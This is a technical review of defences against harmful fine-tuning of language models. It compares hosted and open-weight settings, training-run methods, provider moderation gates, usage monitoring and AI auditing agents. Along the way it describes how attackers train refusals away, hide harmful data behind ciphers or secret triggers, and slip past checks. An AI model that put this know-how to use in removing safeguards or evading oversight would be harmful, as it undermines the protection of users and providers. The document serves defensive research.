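For the fourth question, skipping a method is different from undoing it. Someone with the weights can skip a training recipe by using another one. They cannot skip a protection that is already in the weights, but they may be able to train it away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to decide which safeguards matter specifically for open models. The safeguard must apply to a released model, and users must not be able to disable it trivially. A filter on the model's output fails this test because a user can switch it off.

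Some protections lie outside the weights. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes between behaviour trained into the model, controls in the software that runs it, and controls held by the provider. Someone who controls the weights can remove the trained behaviour, but they would also need to control the platform to remove a separate moderation filter, an account limit or the threat of suspension. On a hosted service, these controls can still work after a customer has trained away the model's refusals.

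### Two settings and two kinds of user

A fine-tuning-stage method offers no protection against a malicious user who holds the weights, because that user can skip it. But a cooperative user may run it voluntarily, without a host enforcing it. The claim that a method "only makes sense when hosted" therefore applies only to malicious users.

Voluntary use depends on the resources a method requires. Scoring the data for GradShield takes about as much computing as one epoch of training, and the user then has to train again. Other methods need refusal examples or reference models that a small company may not have. A developer who publishes these along with the weights, in a form that works with common training software, would probably protect more cooperative users than one who only describes the method in a paper.

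A cooperative downloader is often a provider too. For example, a start-up that builds a public chatbot on Llama uses Meta's weights and serves the model to visitors, who are the possible attackers in its threat model. Li and colleagues say that BackdoorAlign's secret string limits the method's use with open weights, which is true if the possible attacker holds the weights. But the start-up controls the prompts that reach its model, and can keep the string secret from its visitors.

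A malicious customer of a hosted service usually cannot skip the provider's safety methods, but may get around them. GradShield, for example, covers only some malicious customers. Hu and colleagues exclude attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher or behind a secret trigger, because these could fool the safety test GradShield relies on.

### Splitting Antibody in two

*Antibody* shows why it helps to sort the parts of a method separately. It combines an alignment stage with a fine-tuning stage.

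In *Antibody*'s alignment stage, the provider adds two aims to ordinary safety training. The first is to make harmful examples produce only small gradients, so that later training on them changes the model little. The second is to make the model keep refusing after a simulated harmful update. The provider needs a set of refusals and a set of harmful answers, but nothing from the eventual user. A developer could do the same training before publishing a model, and the released weights would include its effects.

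The fine-tuning stage weights each training example by comparing how likely the model is to produce the example's answer with how likely it is to produce a stock refusal. If the refusal is relatively likely, the example is probably harmful and counts for less. This rule is part of the training program, so it cannot be included in the released model weights. A malicious downloader would use an ordinary training program without the rule, but a cooperative one could apply it using only their own data, the downloaded model and a stock refusal.

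Zloczower and colleagues divide the method the same way. Their review of defences for open weights includes the alignment stage but leaves out the reweighting because it requires a provider in control.

The results are harder to split than the method. The simulated-update training partly serves to keep the reweighting accurate, so some of the alignment stage prepares for a step that a malicious downloader will omit. In *Antibody*'s main test, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% to 13% with the small-gradient training alone and to about 1% with the full method. *Antibody* gives no figure for both alignment aims without reweighting, which is the combination a developer would release. The 1% figure depends on reweighting, so quoting it for published weights would overstate their protection.

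Zloczower and colleagues attacked models defended with Booster, an alignment-stage method whose update rule is nearly the same as *Antibody*'s small-gradient training. Harmfulness rose in every attack. They did not attack *Antibody* itself, so this is the closest evidence they offer about it.

### Where the main families fit

The table applies the four questions to the main families of methods. "Yes" means the method can act against the risk from that kind of user, though it may still fail. "Optional" means it acts only if the user chooses to apply it. The hosted columns assume the provider sets the training recipe and keeps the weights.

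| Family | Hosted, cooperative user | Hosted, malicious user | Open weights, cooperative user | Open weights, malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful text before pre-training | Yes: the customer starts from the filtered model | Yes: the customer must teach the missing knowledge through uploads | Yes: it comes with the download | Yes: the user cannot skip it, but can try to train the knowledge back in |
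| Hardening the model during safety training | Yes: it asks nothing of the customer | Yes: the customer has limited means to undo it | Yes: it comes with the download | Yes: the user cannot skip it, but can keep training until it fails |
| Filtering the fine-tuning data | Yes: it can catch examples the customer missed | Yes, if the provider can read the data; the customer may disguise them | Optional: the user has the data and the model | No: the user wants the harmful examples |
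| Changing the run, by limiting drift, adding refusals or reweighting | Yes: the provider sets the recipe | Yes: the customer cannot change the recipe | Optional: the user may need safety data from elsewhere | No: the user picks an ordinary recipe |
| Adding a safety prompt or secret string | Yes: the provider adds it to each request | Yes, while the provider controls the full prompt | Optional: it can protect against the user's own visitors | No: the user leaves it out |
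| Repairing the finished weights | Yes: the provider does it before serving the model | Yes: the customer never holds the unrepaired copy | Optional: the user may need reference models | No: the user keeps the unrepaired copy |
| Testing the model before use | Yes: it can reveal accidental damage | Yes: the provider can refuse to serve the model | Optional: the user can decide not to deploy | No: nobody can make the user act on the result |
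| Filtering and monitoring use | Yes: the provider runs the servers | Yes: these controls lie outside the weights | Optional: the user can run a filter on their own service | No: the user switches the filter off |

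## Methods that change the training run

Whoever runs a fine-tuning job can freeze some of the weights, mix in safety examples, reduce the influence of suspicious examples, or add a penalty to the training loss. Researchers designed most of these methods for hosted services, where the customer cannot remove them. In the best published results, the share of harmful answers falls below 10% with little loss of performance on the customer's task. But those results hold for particular models and settings, and an early experiment with frozen weights showed that safety can collapse even when the defender controls the run.

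### Freezing the weights behind refusals

If a small part of the model produces its refusals, the simplest protection is to leave that part untrained. At each step, training moves the weights θ against the gradient g, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. Freezing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which is 0 for protected weights and 1 for the rest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(m \odot g_t)$$

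A language model passes each prompt through a stack of layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, identifies a short run of consecutive layers near the middle as crucial to safety. The researchers located these layers by comparing how vectors change from layer to layer for malicious and ordinary questions. To find exactly where the run starts and ends, they scaled the weights of candidate layers and measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests. Their method freezes these layers and trains the rest. They report that it preserves safety far better than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computing.

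Freezing layers may still reduce performance on the customer's task, because frozen layers cannot adapt to it. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes this as an inherent limit of freezing methods and proposes a data filter instead.

An earlier test of freezing had poor results. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) ranked individual weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance to refusals and excluded those that also mattered for general ability. Deleting the top-ranked weights that remained, less than 3% of the model's total, made the model comply with nearly every harmful request while keeping most of its general ability. Freezing those weights therefore looked promising.

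The researchers froze increasing shares of the model, starting with the weights most important to safety, and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca examples. With nothing frozen, 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94%. The rate was still 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing lowered the rate substantially only when the training set had ten examples, where freezing 67% of the weights cut it from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes through the model that bypass the frozen weights.

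This is an old result on one family of models, and the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which tends to overstate harm. The training was probably harsh too, because Qi and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 5.2% with a similar keyword search after training the same model on the whole Alpaca dataset. Still, the model lost its refusals even though the frozen weights stayed frozen throughout. A malicious user could have unfrozen them, so this method needs provider control to work against such a user, but the experiment shows that provider control may not be enough.

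Later evidence mostly supports the idea of alternative routes around refusals. *Safety Anchor* reports an experiment that shrank LoRA's small matrices to single vectors, fixed one vector of each pair at random and trained only the other on harmful data. This confined weight changes to a tiny, randomly chosen part of the space, yet harmful behaviour returned in every trial. If training can get around refusals under every random restriction tested, freezing a carefully chosen few percent of the weights is unlikely to block every route.

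Freezing whole layers may still work better than freezing scattered weights. A provider considering it should test it with at least 100 fine-tuning examples, because the freezing defence that Wei and colleagues tried looked useful only with ten.

*Addition by Subtraction* (November 2026) responds to the finding that so few weights carry the refusals. Its method freezes the neurons most important for safety, then gradually deletes them during a fine-tuning run, starting with the most important, so that other parts of the model have to take over. Attacks that disable a few neurons then stop working. This helps against someone who edits the weights, but it doesn't show that the new safety neurons would survive further training.

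Ordinary training software lets users choose which layers to freeze. A malicious user who has downloaded the model will leave every layer trainable, while a cooperative one has a small incentive to freeze some because doing so reduces computation.

### Projecting the update onto a safety direction

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, let the training run change the weights freely and then correct the change. For each layer that LoRA adapts, they subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat model. The difference, V, shows what chat training changed. They use it to transform the customer's LoRA update ΔW:

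$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W \ \text{ if } \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W) < \tau$$

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, and the cosine measures how closely the original and transformed updates align. Each layer keeps its original update unless the cosine falls below the threshold τ, in which case the transformed update replaces it. The transformation favours directions that chat training changed a lot. These reflect what the model learned about following instructions as well as its safety training, so they are not specific to safety, despite the name "safety direction".

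The paper also gives an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is suspect because the Llama-2-7B matrices in these experiments are square. For a square V, the formula is either undefined or equal to the identity matrix, which would leave the update unchanged. Its fairly good reported score presumably depends on how the software handled the inverse. The version with C avoids this problem and is about 250 times faster to compute.

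In the main attack, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised average harmfulness, as scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, from 1.06 to 4.66, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.06. But the researchers applied Safe LoRA's correction to every layer in this test, and the corrected model also scored almost the same as the original on MT-Bench, a measure of general usefulness (6.34 and 6.31). The correction may therefore have cancelled most of the training. That would be fine when all the data are harmful, but the test gives little evidence of whether a customer training on a legitimate task would keep the benefits.

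In a more informative test, the training data were 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples, and the method transformed only seven layers. The harmfulness score was 1.30, compared with 2.63 for ordinary LoRA. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, rose from 34% before fine-tuning to 49.8%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA, so the customer kept nearly all of the benefit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had to transform about 35% of the layers, and it lowered summary quality from 49.0% to 47.6% when the data were entirely harmless.

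The provider needs the chat model, its base version, and access to the finished LoRA matrices before the customer gets them. It doesn't need safety examples or a change to the training objective. Meta publishes both versions of Llama, so any company that hosts Llama can build the safety direction V. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to newer Llama and Qwen models using such published pairs, though the threshold needed tuning for each model. For Qwen-2, *SafeMERGE* also built V with a model safety-tuned for the paper on 500 examples, and most of the projections came out the same.

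The same convenience makes Safe LoRA one of the easier methods for a cooperative downloader to apply. A malicious downloader can keep the uncorrected matrices instead. Hosted customers cannot do that, but Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways around it.

### Mixing in safety examples

The obvious remedy for data that contain no refusals is to add harmful questions answered with refusals. The proportion of these safety examples matters a good deal. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, adding ten to 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.06, while adding ten to about 50,000 examples from Alpaca cut it only from 2.25 to 2.04. The researchers treat the small drop as a weakness of mixing in safety examples, but one in 5,000 is too few to test the method fairly.

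Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data. (The same group later wrote the survey that sorts defences into stages.) The provider trains for K₁ steps on its own safety examples, then for K₂ steps on the customer's data, and repeats. With few safety steps per cycle, the model drifts a long way towards the customer's data and loses its refusals. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving far from where the previous phase ended:

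$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The loss on the safety examples is f, the loss on the customer's data is h, and ρ sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the weights. Huang and colleagues prove that training converges if ρ is large enough, but they do not prove that the resulting model is safe.

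The first experiments tested alternation without the penalty, on Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data. When all 1,000 steps in a cycle used customer data, 51.6% of answers to harmful questions were harmful. With 500 steps on each kind of data, the figure was 46.0%. With no customer data it was still 34.0%, so the starting model was not very safe. Adding the penalty lowered harmfulness by up to another 6.5 percentage points and reduced task accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

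Three later papers used Lisa as a baseline, which gives an unusually good check on it. The runs below all used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from the maths dataset GSM8K. All three papers measured harm as the share of answers that the same moderation model flagged.

| Source and model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Lisa | Maths accuracy, ordinary → Lisa |
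|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody*, Llama-2-7B | 15.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% → 9.6% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 64.7% → 69.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 32.2% | 77.0% → 74.9% |
| *Safety Anchor*, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 40.4% | 82.8% → 72.2% |

Lisa cut harmful answers by three quarters in one experiment and slightly increased them in another. The models and training settings differed, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Results from a single paper may therefore not predict how well Lisa will work elsewhere, and the same is true of newer methods that other groups have not yet tested.

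The results may be uneven partly because the distance weights move from their starting values is a poor measure of safety. *Safety Anchor* includes a test in which researchers trained a model on harmful data while keeping this distance small. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training without that constraint moved the weights more than twice as far. A distance limit tight enough to stop the attack would probably also stop the customer's training.

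Lisa also requires more computing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it increased a job's running time from 0.19 to 0.42 hours and its memory use by about half. The provider has to hold safety examples and decide the order of the data. Someone training downloaded weights can leave the safety examples out, though a cooperative user can include them if the developer or a public dataset supplies them.

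### Giving suspect examples less weight

In *Antibody*'s fine-tuning stage, the training program scores each example by how likely the model is to give its answer y rather than a stock refusal yᵣ. It then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 across the batch of B examples:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

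The temperature τ in this formula sets how sharply the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch has three harmless examples scoring 2 and one harmful example scoring −1. Ordinary training would give each example 25% of the weight. Reweighting gives the harmful one less than 2% and each of the others about 33%. The program recalculates the weights at every step. As the model gets better at the customer's task, the harmless answers become more likely and their scores rise further.

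The main test trained Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with 20% harmful data. After *Antibody*'s safety training, reweighting cut the share of harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%, but maths accuracy fell from 16.0% to 13.8%. Adding the simulated-update training brought harmful answers down to 1.2% and accuracy up to 15.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 10.9% accuracy, so the customer still got a more accurate model, though that gain came from the whole combination of methods.

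*Antibody* was less effective when the fine-tuning task was general instruction following. On AlpacaEval, where training lasted 100 epochs, the full method still left 24% of answers harmful, and the model did slightly worse on the task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Harmfulness also began to rise when the learning rate reached ten times the paper's default. Many hosted customers can set a learning-rate multiplier, so a provider using *Antibody* would have to cap the multiplier or test the method at the highest value customers can choose.

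The scores depend on the model giving a refusal a substantial probability. It should do so for an openly harmful question, but probably not for the obedience examples from 2023, which contained nothing worth refusing. Those examples could still get high weights and do damage. The formula may also penalize long answers, since the probability of a whole answer falls with every added word. *Antibody*'s derivation avoids this by assuming that all answers have similar lengths, which may not be true of a customer's data.

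Reweighting requires control over how much each training example counts. A user who runs the training can restore equal weights by deleting a line or two of code.

### Penalizing a pattern in the model's attention

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much every token draws on the others. Heads often put a lot of attention on one token that carries little meaning, usually the first, a pattern called an attention sink. Liu and colleagues noticed that the sink's strength differs between harmful answers and refusals, and they used this difference to build a defence called Surgery.

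The provider needs harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and harmful questions paired with refusals. At each training step, its program measures the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink in each head h. It does this for a batch of harmful answers (giving α_h(X_m)) and a batch of refusals (α_h(X_r)). The penalty applies only to heads where the harmful answers have the stronger sink:

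$$\min_w\ f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)\bigr)$$

The customer's loss is f, the set of heads is 𝓗, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used a λ of 300.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Surgery reduced harmful answers from 27.6% to 8.9% and raised maths accuracy from 64.7% to 68.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 11.3% and accuracy from 90.7% to 89.7%. The method also reduced harmful answers from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data were clean, which makes it relevant to accidental damage. It added about three minutes to an eleven-minute job.

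The results are sensitive to the settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, harmful answers rose to 23.3% and maths accuracy collapsed to 6.2%, though accuracy also collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning. With a rate ten times lower, harmful answers fell to 1.5%, but maths accuracy was only 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning at the same rate. Raising λ from 300 to 500 made almost no difference on Llama but doubled the harmful answers on Qwen. A provider would therefore have to tune the penalty for every model it offers.

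The explanation for why Surgery works is less convincing than its results. In one test, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to half increased the number of heads with a stronger sink on harmful answers only from 553 to 580. The researchers also switched off groups of heads to see which ones cause harmful behaviour, but their description of the outcome contradicts itself. The penalty may be useful even if attention sinks are only a symptom of harmful behaviour.

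A user who controls the training can disable the penalty by setting its weight, λ, to zero. A customer of a typical hosted service could not add the penalty even if they wanted to, because it requires access to the model's attention during training.

### Anchoring the final state

*Safety Anchor* applies its constraint at the end of the model, where the last layer outputs a list of numbers called the final hidden state, h. The model compares h with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better the match, the more likely that token is to come next. However training changes the earlier layers, the model still has to compute its answer from h.

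Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful questions, the anchors, through the original model and saves the final state for each. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any movement away from the saved states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}} \lVert h_\theta(x') - h_{\text{ref}}(x')\rVert_2^2$$

𝒳 is the set of anchors, and the main experiments used eight of them with λ = 50. On Llama-3.1-8B with 10% harmful data, the average share of harmful answers across four tasks was 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.7% with the anchors. Average task performance was about the same (78.1% and 78.2%), and training took about 7% longer. The protection also held when harmful examples made up 30% of the data, and in a run of 50 epochs.

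A single randomly chosen anchor lowered harmful answers on one task from 67.8% to about 6%. This seems to work because the original model gives nearly all harmful questions similar final states. Unseen harmful questions were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. Holding the anchor's state in place therefore also holds the states of other harmful questions, while leaving those for the customer's task mostly free to change.

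The same penalty was much less effective at layer 30 of 32 than at the last layer. 55.9% of answers were harmful when it was applied at layer 30, because the remaining layers could undo its effect. This is also evidence against relying on a protected band of middle layers, although constraining a layer's output is different from freezing its weights.

The penalty acts on the model's state just before it starts its answer, so it most directly controls how the answer begins. An attacker might train the model on answers that open safely and turn harmful later. The experiments covered ordinary harmful examples and a hidden trigger, which the method handled well (4.7% harmful answers, against 65.7% without it), but a provider should test for delayed harm before relying on the method. The method also preserves the original model's behavior, so if that model answers a dangerous question, the penalty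 will help keep it answering after fine-tuning.

Safety Anchor requires control of the training objective and access to the final hidden states. A cooperative downloader could apply it using only the original model and a handful of questions, but a malicious one would drop the second term from the objective.

### Adding a trait so that the model need not learn it

Unlike the methods so far, which resist an unwanted change, preventative steering supplies the change from outside during training and removes it afterwards. It comes from 2025 research on persona vectors, summarized in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery.

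To find it, researchers start from a plain description of the trait and collect the model's activations on answers that show it and answers that don't. The vector v is the difference between the two averages, taken at the layer where adding it has the strongest effect on behaviour. During fine-tuning, the provider adds v to the activations h at that layer:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

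If a customer's examples are useful but full of flattery, ordinary training would teach the model to flatter people. With a positive α, the vector already pushes the model towards flattery during training, so the weights need to move less in that direction to fit the examples. The provider stops adding the vector when training ends, and the finished model should flatter less than it would after ordinary training.

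This method requires choosing the trait in advance, and a vector for flattery might not protect refusals of dangerous requests. To use the method against safety erosion, a provider would have to build a suitable vector and measure harmful answers directly. It would also need to test how much the method hurts performance on the customer's task, since a larger α changes more of what the model computes during training.

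Preventative steering requires control of the model's internal computation during training. A malicious user who downloads the weights can train without the steering vector. They can also add the vector when running the model, which brings out the trait without any training.

### What the papers let the provider have

Each method assumes a provider with particular materials and powers, and some of these assumptions are much easier to meet than others.

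| Method | What the provider must hold | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety layers | Malicious and ordinary questions, to locate the layers | Which weights train |
| Safe LoRA | The model before and after safety training | The finished LoRA matrices |
| Lisa | Harmful questions with refusals | The order of the data and the objective |
| *Antibody*'s reweighting | A stock refusal; its preparatory safety training also needs harmful answers | How much each example counts |
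| Surgery | Harmful questions with refusals and with harmful answers | The objective, with access to attention |
| Safety Anchor | The original model and one to eight harmful questions | The objective, with access to final states |
| Preventative steering | A description of the trait | Activations during training |

Liu and colleagues point out that public datasets such as BeaverTails can supply the harmful answers a defender needs. A company like Nebius, which hosts Llama without Meta's safety data, could use them. However, *Antibody*, Surgery and Safety Anchor all took both the attacker's harmful examples and the defender's material from BeaverTails or datasets derived from it. The researchers used different examples for each side, but a real attacker's data may look nothing like the provider's. Liu and colleagues also tested Surgery on harmful questions from two other collections, where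 it left 9.5% and 13.0% of answers harmful. The attacker's training data still came from the same source as the defender's, so these tests don't show how well Surgery resists an attack with unfamiliar training data.

Whether the provider can see the customer's data is less clear. *Safety Anchor* assumes the provider has no access to the private training data, yet its algorithm computes the customer's loss on those data at every step. The assumption makes sense if it means that no employee or filter inspects the examples. It would fail if the customer trained on their own machines and sent back only the result, because then the provider would not control the objective either. *Antibody* needs slightly more access because its program has to score each example, but no person has to read them.

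Google and Amazon, and OpenAI until its service closes, can meet nearly all of these assumptions for their own models. They run the training code, and as the developers they should have earlier versions of their models and plenty of refusal data. But they don't fully control the settings. Google's customers choose a learning-rate multiplier and an adapter size, and these papers mostly report results at one or two default settings. Nova Forge's early checkpoints fit the assumptions less well, since their refusals may be too weak for *Antibody* to score against.

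The experiments here used supervised training, so they don't show whether these methods work with reinforcement fine-tuning. *Antibody*'s formula needs a target answer for every prompt, which a reinforcement job may not have. A provider could add the penalties in *Surgery* and *Safety Anchor* to a reinforcement objective, because they use the provider's own questions.

For open models on Nebius or Microsoft's serverless service, the host can apply the methods to its own copy. Safe LoRA is especially practical for Llama because its base and chat versions are both public. The protection lasts only as long as the host keeps control of the weights. *Antibody* describes a provider that releases the fine-tuned model to the user. If that means handing over the weights, the user can train them again, weighting every example equally.

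A cooperative user of Tinker could alternate between safety and task data, as Lisa does. Surgery and Safety Anchor need access to attention or hidden states, which `forward_backward` and `sample` don't obviously provide, so Thinking Machines would probably have to build either method in itself. It could then require one of them for every job, but users would lose some of the freedom that Tinker offers.

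## Checks before and after the training run

A provider can also check the customer's data before training and the finished model afterward, without changing the training recipe. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this, and they monitor how people use the model. These checks stop some harmful models, but they miss others and sometimes block customers who have done nothing wrong.

### One job from upload to deployment gate

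A customer posted the log of one fine-tuning job on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. According to the log, the customer started a supervised fine-tune of GPT-4.1 mini at 15:31:07, and OpenAI's system finished validating the files seven seconds later. Training finished at 16:18:34. In the same second, the system created the new model and began testing it against OpenAI's usage policies.

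The model already existed, but the customer could not use it until it passed a safety test. The test hit an internal error, OpenAI's system retried it twice, and the job failed. Several other customers replied that they had the same problem. The fault was apparently in the test, but the customer still could not use the model, just as if the test had found it unsafe.

A job can also fail before training. The customer who started the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* got a message that the file was blocked because it either had too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies or was an attempt to create outputs that would. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few, but the message didn't give the limit.

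After training, OpenAI tests the model before it can be deployed. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories of content. Three concern hate and threatening harassment, two sexual content, two self-harm and two sensitive data. The other four are violence, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. The customer can then revise the data and train again. The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test examples, so an outsider can't tell how much safety erosion a model can have and still pass.

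Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two evaluations for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. The first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. For the second, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the newly trained model and measures how often the same four kinds of harmful content appear. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model.

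Customers cannot change the thresholds for either evaluation, and they pay nothing for a job that fails one. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This limits how much customer data it stores, but it also leaves little evidence for anyone who later wants to examine how well the evaluations worked. Customers cannot avoid evaluation by pausing a job early, because Microsoft must evaluate the resulting checkpoint before they can deploy it.

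### What the categories leave out

Microsoft's four categories don't cover instructions for fraud or hacking unless the answer is also violent or hateful. OpenAI's category for illicit acts should catch many of these, and may also catch help with biological or chemical weapons. But its example of an illicit request is "how to shoplift", and a single threshold for the whole category could give shoplifting and nerve agents the same weight, so a model could pass while failing on the few questions that matter most.

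Neither list has a category for deceiving the user, or for writing insecure code when someone asked for ordinary code. Microsoft names manipulation and privacy among the risks of fine-tuned models, but its evaluation has no category for either. Both lists cover what a model writes, but a model that runs commands and sends messages on someone's behalf can do damage without writing anything hateful or violent, so a customer building such an agent needs other tests. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations.

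Adding more categories would not catch all harmful training. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed on OpenAI's service that checks on individual items can miss it.

### Monitoring the model and the account

A provider can keep checking a hosted model for as long as anyone uses it. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes using a classifier to sort requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

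A week is too long if the attacker needs only one answer, so OpenAI can also hold back a response while it runs further checks, and cancel the request if the checks fail. A company that serves the public can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person without affecting the company's access. OpenAI says it cannot currently lift such a block.

OpenAI currently aims these restrictions at suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which its 13 categories don't name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also lists cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the company's safeguards. Together, these could cover several areas that the gate misses. But GPT-5 is not on OpenAI's list of tunable models, so an assessor should ask whether a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gets the same monitoring.

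Microsoft's software flags suspicious content, and authorized employees may review it. If abuse passes a certain threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action. Some customers can apply to opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Two customers with the same fine-tuned model can therefore receive different levels of supervision.

Monitoring also intrudes more on customers' privacy than a one-off check, because the provider examines every request. *Beyond Training*, the taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, makes this point about monitoring in general. It also finds that the controls now available work only against users of low or medium capability, when the company running the model cooperates.

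### Auditing agents

A check that uses the same questions for every model will miss a model that misbehaves only when prompted in a particular way. The training data may contain clues about which prompts trigger the misbehavior, so it makes sense to examine the data and the model together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to do this.

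The auditor had the dataset and the models from before and after fine-tuning. It could read examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and reword them to match patterns it had noticed in the data. It used these tools in any order, typically for around 20 turns, and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider decides what score is high enough to flag.

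The researchers tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier papers and five harmless fine-tunes. They trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, so all had passed OpenAI's checks as they stood in 2025. The harmless datasets were deliberately hard cases, including Alpaca, text in Kashmiri, a protein dataset about disease, and insecure code written for teaching. Each version of the auditor ran 20 audits per model, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

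| What the auditor could do | Malicious audits flagged, with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus reworded harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
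| Read and question, with a lead auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The auditor had a 56.2% detection rate with 1% false alarms, and it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The standard requests alone, which are closest to an ordinary gate, detected 19.4%.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile, though, because it allows one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. With a cut-off strict enough to exclude that false alarm, the same auditor's detection rate falls to 6.2%. The versions with reworded requests or a lead auditor lose only a few percentage points, so a provider would probably be wiser to start with one of those.

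The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. One alarm in 100 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%. But these trials were repeated audits of only five models, so they were not independent, and real customers' jobs will vary far more. Several of the harmless jobs scored high for understandable reasons. The auditor mistook the protein data for false medical information, and the Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently.

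Audits are inexpensive compared with fine-tuning. An audit limited to reading the data and questioning the models cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. Ten such audits and a lead auditor should cost around a tenth as much as the fine-tune. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt too, with data that confuses or misleads the auditor. Their own attempts to distract the auditor failed.

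### How many flagged jobs are innocent

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but what it means for customers depends on how rare malicious jobs are. Let m be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged jobs that are innocent is then

$$\frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + d\,m}$$

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month and uses the auditor with d = 56.2% and f = 1%. The number of jobs and the malicious shares below are hypothetical because providers don't publish these figures.

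| Malicious share | Malicious jobs caught | Malicious jobs missed | Innocent jobs flagged | Innocent share of flagged jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 562 | 438 | 90 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 | 44 | 99 | 64% |
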